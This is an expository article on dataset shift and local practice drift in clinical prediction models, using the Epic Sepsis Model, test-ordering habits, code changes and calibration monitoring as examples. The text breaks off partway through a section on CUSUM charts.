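# Detecting local practice drift in clinical prediction models

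## Clinical prediction models and what drift means

A clinical prediction model is a formula or learned program that estimates the probability of a diagnosis or future event from a patient's recorded data. Hospitals use these models to decide whom to check first, whom to treat and whom to send home. Developers build them from records of past care, so the estimates can be wrong when current patients, tests, treatments or record-keeping differ from those in the original data. Statisticians call this mismatch dataset shift. When it develops over time, it is usually called drift.

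In a well-known case, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off an automated sepsis alert in April 2020. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and doctors often cannot be sure that a patient has it while it is developing. The alert came from the Epic Sepsis Model, which the health-records company Epic Systems made and hundreds of US hospitals had installed. The model calculated a score from 0 to 100 for each inpatient every 15 minutes. Karandeep Singh, who headed the hospital's committee for such tools, said in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the score is the percent chance of sepsis in the next six hours. Michigan's wards had set the alert to fire at a score of 6.

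The pause came between three and four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient. Nurses had reported a rise in alerts to levels that Singh said "felt untenable". In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to the New England Journal of Medicine that Singh co-signed, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) blamed dataset shift. The pandemic had changed the hospital's patient population, and with it the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, because COVID-19 causes fever by itself. In *Bacterial coinfections with coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19)*, Huang, Furukawa and colleagues (2021) reviewed the charts of 277 inpatients with COVID-19 pneumonia. They found fever in 59.3% of those who received antibiotics within 48 hours and in 41.2% of those who did not, so fever was common even where doctors had seen no need for early antibiotics.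 A formula that gives temperature the weight it deserved in 2019 would overstate the risk of bacterial sepsis in such patients.

The committee had acted on what nurses told it. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) later counted the alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's. They applied a threshold of 6 at every hospital, counted at most one alert per patient per day, and aligned the hospitals' data by the week of each hospital's first COVID-19 case.

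| Week | Patients in the 24 hospitals | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

From the third week before to the third week after, daily alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. The share of patients with alerts grew at most of the larger hospitals, while the pattern varied among the smaller ones. Michigan's pause coincided with the rise in alerts, so the nurses had noticed a real change.

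Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts had become less accurate. They pointed out that hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and that the remaining patients were sicker, which could explain the larger share. If none of the patients who stayed away would have triggered an alert, the original 953 daily alerts would be spread over 6,634 patients, or 14%. Cancellations alone could therefore raise the share from 9% to at most 14%, but they could not add alerts to the daily total. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who were at higher risk than before, or whose recorded data merely resembled those of patients at higher risk.

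Many patients were certainly very ill, since more than a quarter of those in hospital in the first wave went to intensive care or died. If the patients with new alerts developed sepsis as often as their scores implied, the model was working and the hospital had a staffing problem. The alerts were false if those patients had only a viral fever. Because the number of alerts would be the same in both cases, someone has to decide whether severe COVID-19 counts as sepsis, then check how many patients with and without alerts developed sepsis. Even a correct alert might have prompted the wrong response, since many hospitals had designed their sepsis routines for bacterial infection.

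The letter, published in July 2021, called the alerting "spurious". The alert study, which Singh also co-wrote, followed in November and described dataset shift only as a possible cause. Its more cautious wording fits the evidence better. That does not make the pause a mistake, because nurses who cannot keep up with alerts gain little even from accurate ones.

### From predictors to an alert

Developers start from the development data, the patient records from which they build the model. For each past patient the records hold the predictors, such as age or the last lactate value, and the outcome, which is the event of interest as the data record it. The first version of Epic's model is a penalized logistic regression. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters. A logistic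 regression multiplies each predictor by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability p:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

The x's are the predictors and the b's are their weights. Fitting the model means finding the weights whose predictions best match the recorded outcomes, while the penalty pulls the weights towards zero to keep the formula from fitting chance patterns in the data. Every hospital that installs the model then uses the same fixed weights, whatever its patients are like.

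What a model predicts depends on how its developer defines the outcome. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explained that Epic used cases billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Billing habits differ between hospitals, and clinicians miss cases. A model fitted to such data estimates the chance that staff will recognise and bill for sepsis, which is close to the chance of sepsis only where staff do both reliably.

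A hospital that installs a model connects each predictor to a field in its own record system and chooses the alert threshold. Raising the threshold reduces the number of alerts but misses more patients, as MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* (2021) explained. Thresholds also vary in practice, and *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled studies of Epic's model that had used thresholds of 5, 6 and 8.

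A threshold that looks strict can still produce mostly false alarms. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* covers 31,951 hospitalizations, of which 1,049 (3.3%) involved sepsis. At a threshold of 25, the alert fired for 62% of the sepsis cases (its sensitivity), or about 650 hospitalizations. It did not fire for 87.6% of the others (its specificity), but it did for the remaining 12.4%, or about 3,830. Only 14.5% of alerts were therefore correct (the positive predictive value), with roughly six false alerts for each true one. Positive predictive value falls as the outcome becomes rarer, even if sensitivity and specificity hold steady.

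### Discrimination and calibration

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. It is usually measured by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how well predicted risks match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the outcome.

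A model can lose calibration while keeping its discrimination. For example, a hypothetical model sorts patients into two groups, with predicted risks of 50% and 6%. In the first year, 200 of 1,000 patients have the outcome. In the second year, the outcome is half as common, but the characteristics of patients with the outcome are the same as before, and so are those of patients without it.

| | High-score group | Low-score group |
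|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk, both years | 50% | 6% |
| Year 1, patients with / without the outcome | 160 / 160 | 40 / 640 |
| Year 1, observed risk | 50% | 6% |
| Year 2, patients with / without the outcome | 80 / 160 | 20 / 640 |
| Year 2, observed risk | 33% | 3% |

In both years, 80% of patients with the outcome fall in the high-score group and 80% of patients without it fall in the low-score group. If we pick one patient with the outcome and one without it at random, the patient with the outcome has the higher score with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the two tie with probability 0.32. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80 in both years. A hospital that tracked only the AUROC would therefore miss that, in the second year, the model predicts roughly 160 cases and only 100 occur.

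*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* uses the AUROC, because incidence and the choice of threshold do not affect it, together with a measure of calibration. The pairing is sensible. However, a change in incidence leaves the AUROC unchanged only if patients with the outcome, and patients without it, still look as they did before.

### Three kinds of shift

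Write x for a patient's predictors and y for the outcome. The joint distribution P(x, y) says how often each combination of the two occurs in a given hospital, and there are two ways to split it:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

In the first form, P(x) is the mix of patients and P(y | x) is the risk for a patient with predictors x, which the model estimates. In the second, P(y) is how common the outcome is, and P(x | y) is the distribution of predictors among patients with the outcome and among those without it.

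Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y | x) stays the same. At the hospital in *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms*, the first wave in early 2020 brought fewer elective operations, patients with worse scores on the scale that anaesthetists use to grade illness before surgery, and a larger share of work from departments that handle urgent cases. If a patient of a given age and grade still had the same risk of dying, a model that predicted those risks correctly would remain correct but flag more people. Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, a consensus paper from a working group of the UK medicines regulator, note that the number of patients above a treatment threshold can change substantially with no fault in the model. The AUROC may also change,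 since it is harder to rank patients by risk once the obviously healthy ones have gone.

Prevalence shift is a change in P(y) while P(x | y) stays the same, as in the invented example above. A real case that comes close is a model for predicting bad outcomes of COVID-19. When researchers applied it to 2,892 later admissions at the same six hospitals, they reported in *Assessment of the Performance Consistency of an Adverse Outcome Prediction Tool* that performance had dropped only modestly, with one main exception. The positive predictive value had fallen, probably because far fewer patients were dying or needing ventilation. Bayes' rule shows why a pure prevalence shift is comparatively easy to repair:

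P(y=1 | x) / P(y=0 | x) = [P(y=1) / P(y=0)] × [P(x | y=1) / P(x | y=0)]

The last factor does not change, so every patient's odds change in the same proportion. In the table, the overall odds fell from 1:4 to 1:8, the high-score group's from 1:1 to 1:2, and the low-score group's from 1:16 to 1:32. Halving every patient's predicted odds therefore restores calibration.

Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), the risk for a given set of predictor values. By that definition, a prevalence shift usually involves a concept shift too, but the narrower term is still useful because it identifies cases with a simple correction. The change that the letter describes for fever in April 2020 is harder to correct. The risk associated with a high temperature fell, but the risk associated with other findings did not necessarily fall, so no single correction would make the predictions accurate for all patients.

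Whether a change is concept shift also depends on the model's predictors. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 20% of feverish patients without COVID-19 have bacterial sepsis, compared with 4% of feverish patients with COVID-19. If an epidemic raises the share of feverish patients who have COVID-19 from zero to half, the risk of sepsis among all feverish patients drops from 20% to 12%. This is concept shift for a model that uses temperature alone, but covariate shift for a model that also uses the COVID-19 test result, because the risk within each group is the same and only the mix of patients has changed.

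Rotalinti and colleagues define the categories more loosely. They require only a change in P(x), P(y) or P(y | x), even if other things change too, so a single event can fall into several categories. They accept this, and give COVID-19 vaccination as an example that would change both the prevalence of the disease and its link with death. They also count a new alert threshold as concept drift, which is less convincing because moving a threshold changes neither the patients nor their risks. They are surely right that one cannot tell from a fall in measured performance which kind of shift caused it.

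### Changed settings and atypical settings

Dataset shift covers two situations that people often confuse. A hospital may have changed since last year, or it may never have resembled the sites that supplied the development data. A change can be detected by comparing the hospital with its own past, but detecting a mismatch that was there from the start requires comparing it with the development data or with other hospitals.

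Local practice drift is dataset shift caused by a change in how one hospital or clinic selects, tests, treats or records its patients. An atypical setting is a hospital or clinic whose patients or practice differ markedly from the development data or from comparable sites, even if nothing there has changed. The letter lists many causes of dataset shift, from new software to new billing incentives, and its advice to clinicians mentions both atypical and recently changed practice. Michigan's cancelled operations count as local practice drift because the hospital changed whom it admitted. The virus's effect on fever was also dataset shift, but it was not local practice drift because it didn't come from a change in practice.

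Even a modest decline in a model's performance over time can matter. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model built from intensive-care records from 2008–2010 and applied to patients from 2017–2019. At a risk threshold of 10%, for every 100 patients, 11 of whom would develop sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had in 2008–2010.

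The Epic model was already a poor fit at Michigan before the pandemic. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) examined 38,455 hospitalizations there between December 2018 and October 2019. The model was poorly calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. It triggered alerts in 18% of hospitalizations but missed 67% of patients with sepsis. Comparing April 2020 with the previous autumn could not have revealed this problem, because the model was already performing poorly that autumn.

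The gap may partly reflect the study's methods, though, rather than anything atypical about Michigan. The researchers used a stricter definition of sepsis than Epic's billing codes and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh described the dispute as one about definitions. Epic told MedCity News that the study ignored the fine-tuning a hospital must do before it uses the model, and according to Healthcare IT News the company also argued that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but cannot raise the AUROC, which is calculated across all possible thresholds.

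Comparisons between hospitals give better evidence that the setting matters. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis, multiple illnesses and cancer were more common. The researchers suspected that sepsis is harder to distinguish from the other problems of very sick patients. A hospital with many cancer patients could therefore have a poorly performing alert for years even if nothing there changed.

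Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organizations still ran the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version at four health systems, all of which had tuned it first. It beat the old version at every site, but its AUROC still ranged from 0.82 at Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland. The alert threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that borrowed another's threshold could badly misjudge how many cases its alerts would catch. Once a hospital has tuned the model, its similarity to Epic's original development sites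 matters less, and any change since the records it used for tuning matters more.

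## How changes in practice reach a model's inputs and outcomes

A change in practice can alter the predictors a model receives, the outcome the hospital records, or the relationship between the two. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* has a checklist of 14 possible causes of dataset shift in three groups. The technology group covers new measuring devices, new terminologies for storing data, and new software. The population and setting group covers new kinds of patients and clinics, new treatments, and changes in how common a disease is. The behaviour group covers payment incentives, patients' habits, clinical routines, the naming of diseases, and how staff respond to the model.

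The grouping helps a hospital work out whom to ask about a change, since the IT department knows about software and the billing office about payment rules. It is less useful for working out how a change will affect the predictions, because changes from different groups can harm them in the same way. The letter also puts new treatments under population and setting but new order sets under behaviour, although clinicians decide on both.

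| Change | Letter's group | Usual kind of shift |
|---|---|---|
| An order set makes a test routine | Behaviour | Concept shift, plus a new mix of predictor values |
| The laboratory adopts a more sensitive test | Technology | Concept shift, plus a new mix of predictor values |
| A new record system stores results under new codes | Technology | Concept shift, plus a new mix of predictor values |
| A new classification redefines diagnoses | Technology | Concept shift, plus a new mix if the model uses diagnoses as predictors |
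| Payment rules favour a diagnosis | Behaviour | Concept shift that resembles prevalence shift |
| Doctors prescribe a preventive drug more widely | Population and setting | Concept shift, unless the model records the drug |
| The hospital admits different patients | Population and setting | Covariate or prevalence shift, and concept shift if staff select on signs the model lacks |

In most rows, more than one probability changes at once. In *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) call such combinations "more common than not" in healthcare. They give no count, but the documented cases are mostly consistent with this claim.

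### Test orders

A laboratory result enters the record only if someone orders the test, so its presence reflects a clinician's decision as well as the patient's condition. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, tested how well orders for 272 common tests predicted three-year survival among 669,452 patients seen at two Boston hospitals in one year. After adjustment for age, sex and race, the presence of an order, regardless of the result, predicted whether patients survived for 233 of the tests (86%). Patients who had the test were more likely to die for 211 of these and less likely to die for the other 22, which included cholesterol tests and others that doctors order at routine check-ups.

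The time of a test also predicted survival. Among patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 a.m., 85.4% survived. Among those tested at 4 p.m., 93.0% of patients with an abnormally low count and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count survived. Doctors rarely order blood tests in the middle of the night unless a patient worries them. Agniel and colleagues compared how well each test's result and its timing (the hour, the weekday and the interval since the previous test of the same kind) predicted survival. The result, the timing or both improved the prediction for 174 tests, and timing did better than the result for 118 of them (68%).

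Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues misreport this finding in the letter's appendix, *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*. They write that timing mattered more than the result in up to 86% of tests, but 86% is the figure for the presence of an order. The correct figure, 68%, still supports their point.

The Boston data show how much a model can learn from ordering habits, but they cannot show a model drifting because they come from a single year of visits. A hospital can change ordering habits overnight by revising an order set, a prepared bundle of orders that a clinician submits together.

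Consider a hypothetical sepsis model with one predictor, whether anyone has ordered a lactate. Doctors often order this blood test when they suspect sepsis.

log(p / (1 − p)) = −4.0 + 1.4 × (1 if a lactate was ordered, otherwise 0)

In this example, the model predicts a risk of 1.8% for patients without a lactate order and 6.9% for patients with one, and the alert fires at 5%. At first, 10% of patients have an order and the model is perfectly calibrated. The hospital then adds lactate to its admission order set, and the share with an order rises to 80%. The example assumes that the newly tested patients have the same 1.8% risk as the other previously untested patients.

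| Per 1,000 patients | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a lactate order, and so an alert | 100 | 800 |
| Mean predicted risk | 2.3% | 5.9% |
| Patients who develop sepsis | 23 | 23 |
| Observed risk with a lactate order | 6.9% | 2.4% |
| Observed risk without one | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.52 |

Patients are no sicker, but the model now predicts 59 cases instead of 23 and raises eight times as many alerts. The risk that goes with an order has fallen by almost two thirds, which is concept shift. A hospital could miss this and leave the model alone, because the change in the mix of predictor values is more visible and looks like covariate shift. Lowering every patient's odds by the same factor would correct the average prediction but not the ranking, because the weight on an order would still be 1.4, when about 0.3 fits the new data. A hospital that tracked only sensitivity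 would see it improve from 30% to 84%, because most patients with sepsis would now trigger an alert, along with nearly everyone else.

### Clinicians' suspicion as a hidden predictor

A model that relies on orders may be reflecting what clinicians already suspect. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined this in the first version of Epic's sepsis model, whose predictors include antibiotics. They used 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. For each hospitalization, they took the model's highest score before a cut-off time, then moved the cut-off earlier. Sensitivity and positive predictive value are for Michigan's alert threshold of 6.

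| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before the criteria and before any order suggesting treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The orders were for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture, which tests for bacteria in the blood. In 85% of the hospitalizations with sepsis, clinicians had placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the sepsis criteria. Excluding scores after a blood culture order lowered the AUROC the most, to 0.53, while excluding scores after an order for fluids barely changed it.

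The model's use of orders is one possible explanation for the AUROC of 0.47, which is no better than chance. Another is that the record contains less data of every kind early in a stay. The scoring method may also have lowered the AUROC, because a patient who stays for days without sepsis or any of the four orders has many more chances to reach a high score than one who develops sepsis within hours.

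Kamran and colleagues therefore built a comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any orders. When they moved the cut-off from the sepsis criteria to the first order, the comparison model's AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 and that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Because the earlier cut-off lowered both AUROCs, the extra loss of about 0.06 in Epic's model is a fairer estimate of how much its performance depended on clinicians' actions than its whole drop. Either way, Epic's model could not pick out patients at Michigan before staff had begun to act.

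Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that other organizations had studied the same model in clinical use, with different workflows, and had published findings that it helped patients. Those findings could be true even if the model rarely identifies new cases of sepsis, because an alert might speed up care for a patient whom staff already suspect of having it.

The way developers define sepsis makes this problem likely. Many use Sepsis-3, a definition based on organ dysfunction, as the outcome. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey of 153 clinicians at three medical centres, who read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3. A model trained to predict when patients meet that definition can therefore have hours of clinicians' reactions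 among its predictors.

Changes in routine can also affect such a model. Among the Michigan hospitalizations with sepsis, 38% of lactate orders came from an order set. If the hospital used that set for more admissions, a lactate order would become a weaker sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, as in the invented example.

### New assays and new item codes

A predictor can keep its name while the measurement behind it changes. Troponin, for example, is a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. According to Finlayson and colleagues, older troponin tests were positive almost only in heart attacks, while newer high-sensitivity tests are positive in a variety of conditions. With the newer test, more patients would test positive, and a model built on the older test would overestimate the risk of a heart attack in those whose troponin only the newer test can detect.

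Butler and colleagues use a hypothetical case to show that the right fix for a drop in accuracy depends on its cause. A sepsis model becomes less accurate when it moves to a hospital with different monitoring equipment. The investigators see that the distribution of inputs has changed, assume covariate shift, and give more weight to past patients who resemble the new ones. Performance hardly improves, because the same patient would produce different readings on the two sets of equipment. The remedy is to convert the readings to a common scale.

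A measurement can also stay the same while its name changes. In 2008, the intensive care units at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston replaced their CareVue record system with MetaVision. Heart rate changed from item 211 to item 220045, and every other measurement got a new code too. A model that reads heart rate from item 211 gets no value for later patients, just as if nobody had measured it.

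Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, estimated the damage to predictions using 21,877 intensive-care stays from 2001 to 2012. They built models to predict from the first 24 hours of a stay whether the patient would die in intensive care. For each test year, they retrained the models on all earlier years. One version of the models used 181 raw item codes, and the other used 68 groups into which clinical experts had combined the codes, so both codes for heart rate fed the same predictor.

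| Type of model | Largest fall in AUROC, raw codes | Largest fall in AUROC, grouped codes |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (a neural network for sequences) | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (a neural network designed for missing data) | 0.18 | 0.07 |

With raw codes, performance dropped sharply in 2008, and most models did not recover quickly even when later training data included the new codes. GRU-D began to recover after about two years of new data. The usual way of testing, which mixes all the years at random, would have concealed much of the problem. Tested that way, the random forest on raw codes had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with an average of 0.76 when it was tested on years after those in its training data.

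The experiment was retrospective, and no hospital was using these models. A competent IT department would normally reconnect a live model to the new codes, so the fall of 0.29 shows what could happen if nobody did. But reconnecting it requires someone who knows both systems. Grouping items automatically by their written descriptions worked less well than using the experts' groups, which are specific to this database.

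Grouping solves the problem of one quantity recorded under two names, but it can also merge different quantities under one name. The experts merged finger-stick, serum and whole-blood glucose into a single predictor, which is reasonable if the three agree closely. If a hospital merged old and new troponin results in the same way, the model could not distinguish them.

### Diagnosis codes and payment rules

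Hospitals record diagnoses as codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), and the United States switched from the ninth revision to the tenth in 2015. Finlayson and colleagues summarise an analysis of insurance claims from more than 18 million adults around the switch. In one of every six diagnostic categories, the recorded prevalence changed immediately by more than 20%. Actual disease rates do not change that much overnight, so most of the change must come from how diagnoses were recorded. If a model uses past diagnoses as predictors, some of its patients will seem to have gained or lost a disease.

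Payment changes can have a larger effect. According to the same supplement, recorded cases of non-severe sepsis doubled after Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, introduced new sepsis codes and payment categories. Recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold, and those of sepsis present on admission rose 3.8-fold. Recorded mortality among patients with sepsis fell over the same period.

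The fall in mortality suggests that many of the additional patients were less ill than those who had received the sepsis code before. If so, the change is more than a prevalence shift for a model that predicts the code, because the patients with the outcome are also different. The simple correction for prevalence shift, multiplying every patient's odds by the same factor, would then raise predictions too much for the sickest patients, most of whom would have received the code anyway, and too little for the milder ones.

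Patients can also be hard to identify when their disease has no diagnosis code. Butler and colleagues note that COVID-19 had no ICD-10 diagnosis code of its own until April 2020, and that clinicians recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome. In the first weeks of the pandemic, a model that relied on diagnosis codes could not have separated these patients from others with pneumonia.

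How hard clinicians look for a disease also affects the recorded outcome. *Against reflexive recalibration*, a paper on the causes of miscalibration, discusses a prostate-cancer calculator that underestimated risk among biopsy patients in North America and Europe. Two suggested explanations need different corrections. One is that doctors had gone from taking six tissue samples per biopsy to twelve, which finds more cancers in the same men. The other concerns a predictor, family history. Every participant in the trial used to develop the calculator was asked about it, whereas ordinary clinical records might mention a relative's cancer only if it was aggressive.

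### Treatment

When an effective preventive treatment spreads, patients with the same predictor values have fewer bad outcomes. Suppose a hypothetical group has a 20% risk of heart disease without a drug and 15% with it. If the share taking the drug rises from 10% to 60%, the group's average risk falls from 19.5% to 17%. As with fever and the COVID-19 test result, this is concept shift only for a model that does not include the drug as a predictor.

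Statins, which lower cholesterol, are the standard example. Finlayson and colleagues cite a study in which predictions of cardiovascular disease became badly miscalibrated over time as the disease declined, a trend they say "could be best attributed" to the adoption of statins. *Against reflexive recalibration* describes a model, developed on data from 1989 to 2005, that predicts seven-year risk of chronic heart and metabolic diseases. The model overestimated risk in an Australian study carried out from 2004 to 2012, when more people were taking statins and blood-pressure drugs.

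Treatment is a plausible explanation, but its effect is hard to separate from other causes. *Against reflexive recalibration* also attributes the Australian overestimate to the study's definition of cardiovascular disease, which differed from the one in the development data. Changes in diet can lead a model to overestimate risk too, and the paper suggests lower salt and trans-fat intake as a reason another cardiovascular model did so. To separate these causes, researchers would need to know who took the drugs and how each dataset defined the disease. A model's alerts can also prompt treatment that prevents the predicted outcome, which makes a useful model appear inaccurate.

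### Admission and sedation

Admitting more elderly patients may cause only covariate shift if age is one of the model's inputs. Selection does more harm when staff choose patients using information the model lacks. For example, if beds are short and doctors admit only the patients who look worst, those patients will have a higher risk than their recorded age and test results imply. Referral can have a similar effect. *Against reflexive recalibration* describes a model of atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) that was developed in the general community and underestimated risk at a specialist hospital, where patients had a higher underlying risk.

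The paper's main example of local practice is PRE-DELIRIC, a Dutch model that predicts delirium, or sudden confusion, in intensive care. It uses ten predictors from the first 24 hours, including age, severity of illness, infection, sedatives and morphine. In *Recalibration of the Delirium Prediction Model for ICU Patients (PRE-DELIRIC)*, van den Boogaard, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2014) tested it on 1,824 patients in eight units across six countries. All ten predictors differed in frequency between the units, as did delirium, which had a median rate of 22.5% and an interquartile range of 12.8% to 36.6%. The AUROC was 0.77, compared with 0.85 in the original Dutch study, but calibration was poor. The researchers recalibrated the model by multiplying every weight by 0.4724 and adjusting the constant. This changed predictions of 90%, 50% and 10% to 50%, 26% and 11%, respectively.

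Van den Boogaard and colleagues suggested that patient mix, severity, admission policies, sedation protocols or other treatments might explain the differences between units. They had collected no data on the reasons and declined to speculate further. *Against reflexive recalibration* presents sedation alone as the mechanism. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but van den Boogaard and colleagues did not test it.

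Later results suggest that the problem lay at least partly in the original model. Papadopoulou, Cowan and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of PREdiction of DELIRium in ICu patients (PRE-DELIRIC) model*, applied both versions to 3,312 intensive-care patients in Cambridge, England, between 2017 and 2021. The calibration slope, which is 1 when predictions are spread correctly and lower when they are too extreme, was 0.42 for the original version and 0.91 for the recalibrated one. The original weights were therefore too large by roughly the same factor in Cambridge as in the eight units several years earlier. A fault in the original formula, or an unusual Dutch development population, would explain this more simply than separate local habits that all happened to act in the same direction.

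The model uses morphine dose as a predictor, but the Cambridge unit mostly used two other opioids, fentanyl and remifentanil. Papadopoulou and colleagues converted all opioids to equivalent doses of morphine for their main analysis, then repeated it with morphine alone. The share of patients counted as receiving none rose from 33.8% to 85.4%, and the share in the highest dose category fell from 52.7% to 0.8%. Yet the AUROC fell only from 0.74 to 0.72, a difference that could be due to chance, and calibration stayed about the same. The other nine predictors apparently carried much of the same information. Monitoring only the morphine field would therefore have shown a drastic change, even though the model worked almost as well as it did with the converted doses.

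## Detecting drift from recorded outcomes

The most direct way to detect drift is to compare a model's predictions with what later happened to the patients. A hospital has to store each prediction with its date and match it to the recorded outcome, which may take weeks or months to arrive. Without this routine, errors can last for years. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (Jenkins, Martin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of EuroSCORE, a model of the risk of death after heart surgery. It soon went out of date as patients' outcomes improved, but its successor did not appear until about 13 years after the original. Jenkins and colleagues propose checking predictions after every new patient or at set intervals. Statisticians call this prequential testing, and economic forecasters have long used it.

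### Observed and expected outcomes

The simplest check is the observed-to-expected ratio, which is the number of outcomes that occurred divided by the sum of the predicted risks. In the earlier two-group example, the model predicted about 160 cases in the second year and 100 occurred, a ratio of 0.63. A ratio of 1 means that the predicted total is correct, but the model can still overestimate risk in healthy patients and underestimate it in sick ones.

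Calibration regression also shows whether the error varies with the predicted risk. It uses recent patients to fit a logistic regression with one input, the log-odds of the original prediction p:

log(q / (1 − q)) = a + b × log(p / (1 − p))

Here q is the risk estimated from recent outcomes for patients with prediction p. The calibration intercept a should be 0 and the calibration slope b should be 1. In the two-group example every patient's odds halved, so a would be log(0.5) = −0.69 and b would stay at 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, as with the original delirium model in Cambridge. When the slope differs from 1, the intercept no longer measures the average error, so analysts often fix b at 1 when they estimate a.

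The AUROC detects neither kind of error as long as b is positive. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) defines degradation as a fall in a performance measure to more than a set margin below its value at validation, and lists the AUROC as one possible measure. It also describes a study that followed seven models of acute kidney injury for nine years, during which discrimination held steady and calibration worsened. A monitoring rule that applied this definition to the AUROC would have missed the worsening calibration.

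An alternative to calibration regression is to refit the whole model on recent patients and compare the new coefficients with the old ones. Schnellinger, Yang and colleagues compared the two methods on simulated data modelled on deaths after lung transplantation. In one scenario nothing changed. In the others, the prevalence of the outcome varied between 10% and 20%, the coefficient of one of the ten predictors varied between 0.2 and 0.4, or both varied.

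Calibration regression tended to detect changes sooner, and a larger share of its alarms were correct. With large samples, both methods did well. Schnellinger and colleagues nevertheless suggest refitting for a hospital that cares mainly about changes in individual predictors. Calibration regression needs fewer patients because it estimates only two numbers, but a change in one weight out of ten may barely move either of them.

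Neither method did well when the prevalence and the coefficient changed together. This is a serious limitation because real changes in practice often alter several things at once, as in the order-set example.

When only the frequency of the outcome changes, the intercept is the measure to monitor. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* reports 600 simulated datasets in which the event rate fell from 5% to 2% a year. A model that was not updated kept about the same C-index (the counterpart of the AUROC for survival data) as the updated models, and its slope stayed within 0.02 of 1, but its intercept moved further from zero at each check.

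### CUSUM charts

A ratio for the past year reacts slowly to a change that began last month, while a ratio for the past week is mostly noise. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart needs no fixed period because it adds up the evidence patient by patient. Page introduced it in 1954, and it became a standard tool of industrial quality control. In 2000, Steiner and colleagues adapted it to surgical results, adjusting for how ill each patient was before surgery. Machine-learning researchers use an equivalent procedure called the Page-Hinkley test.

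Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, extended Steiner's chart to cover errors in the spread of predictions as well as their level. The user first chooses a change worth detecting, which turns each prediction p into an alternative prediction g:

g = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

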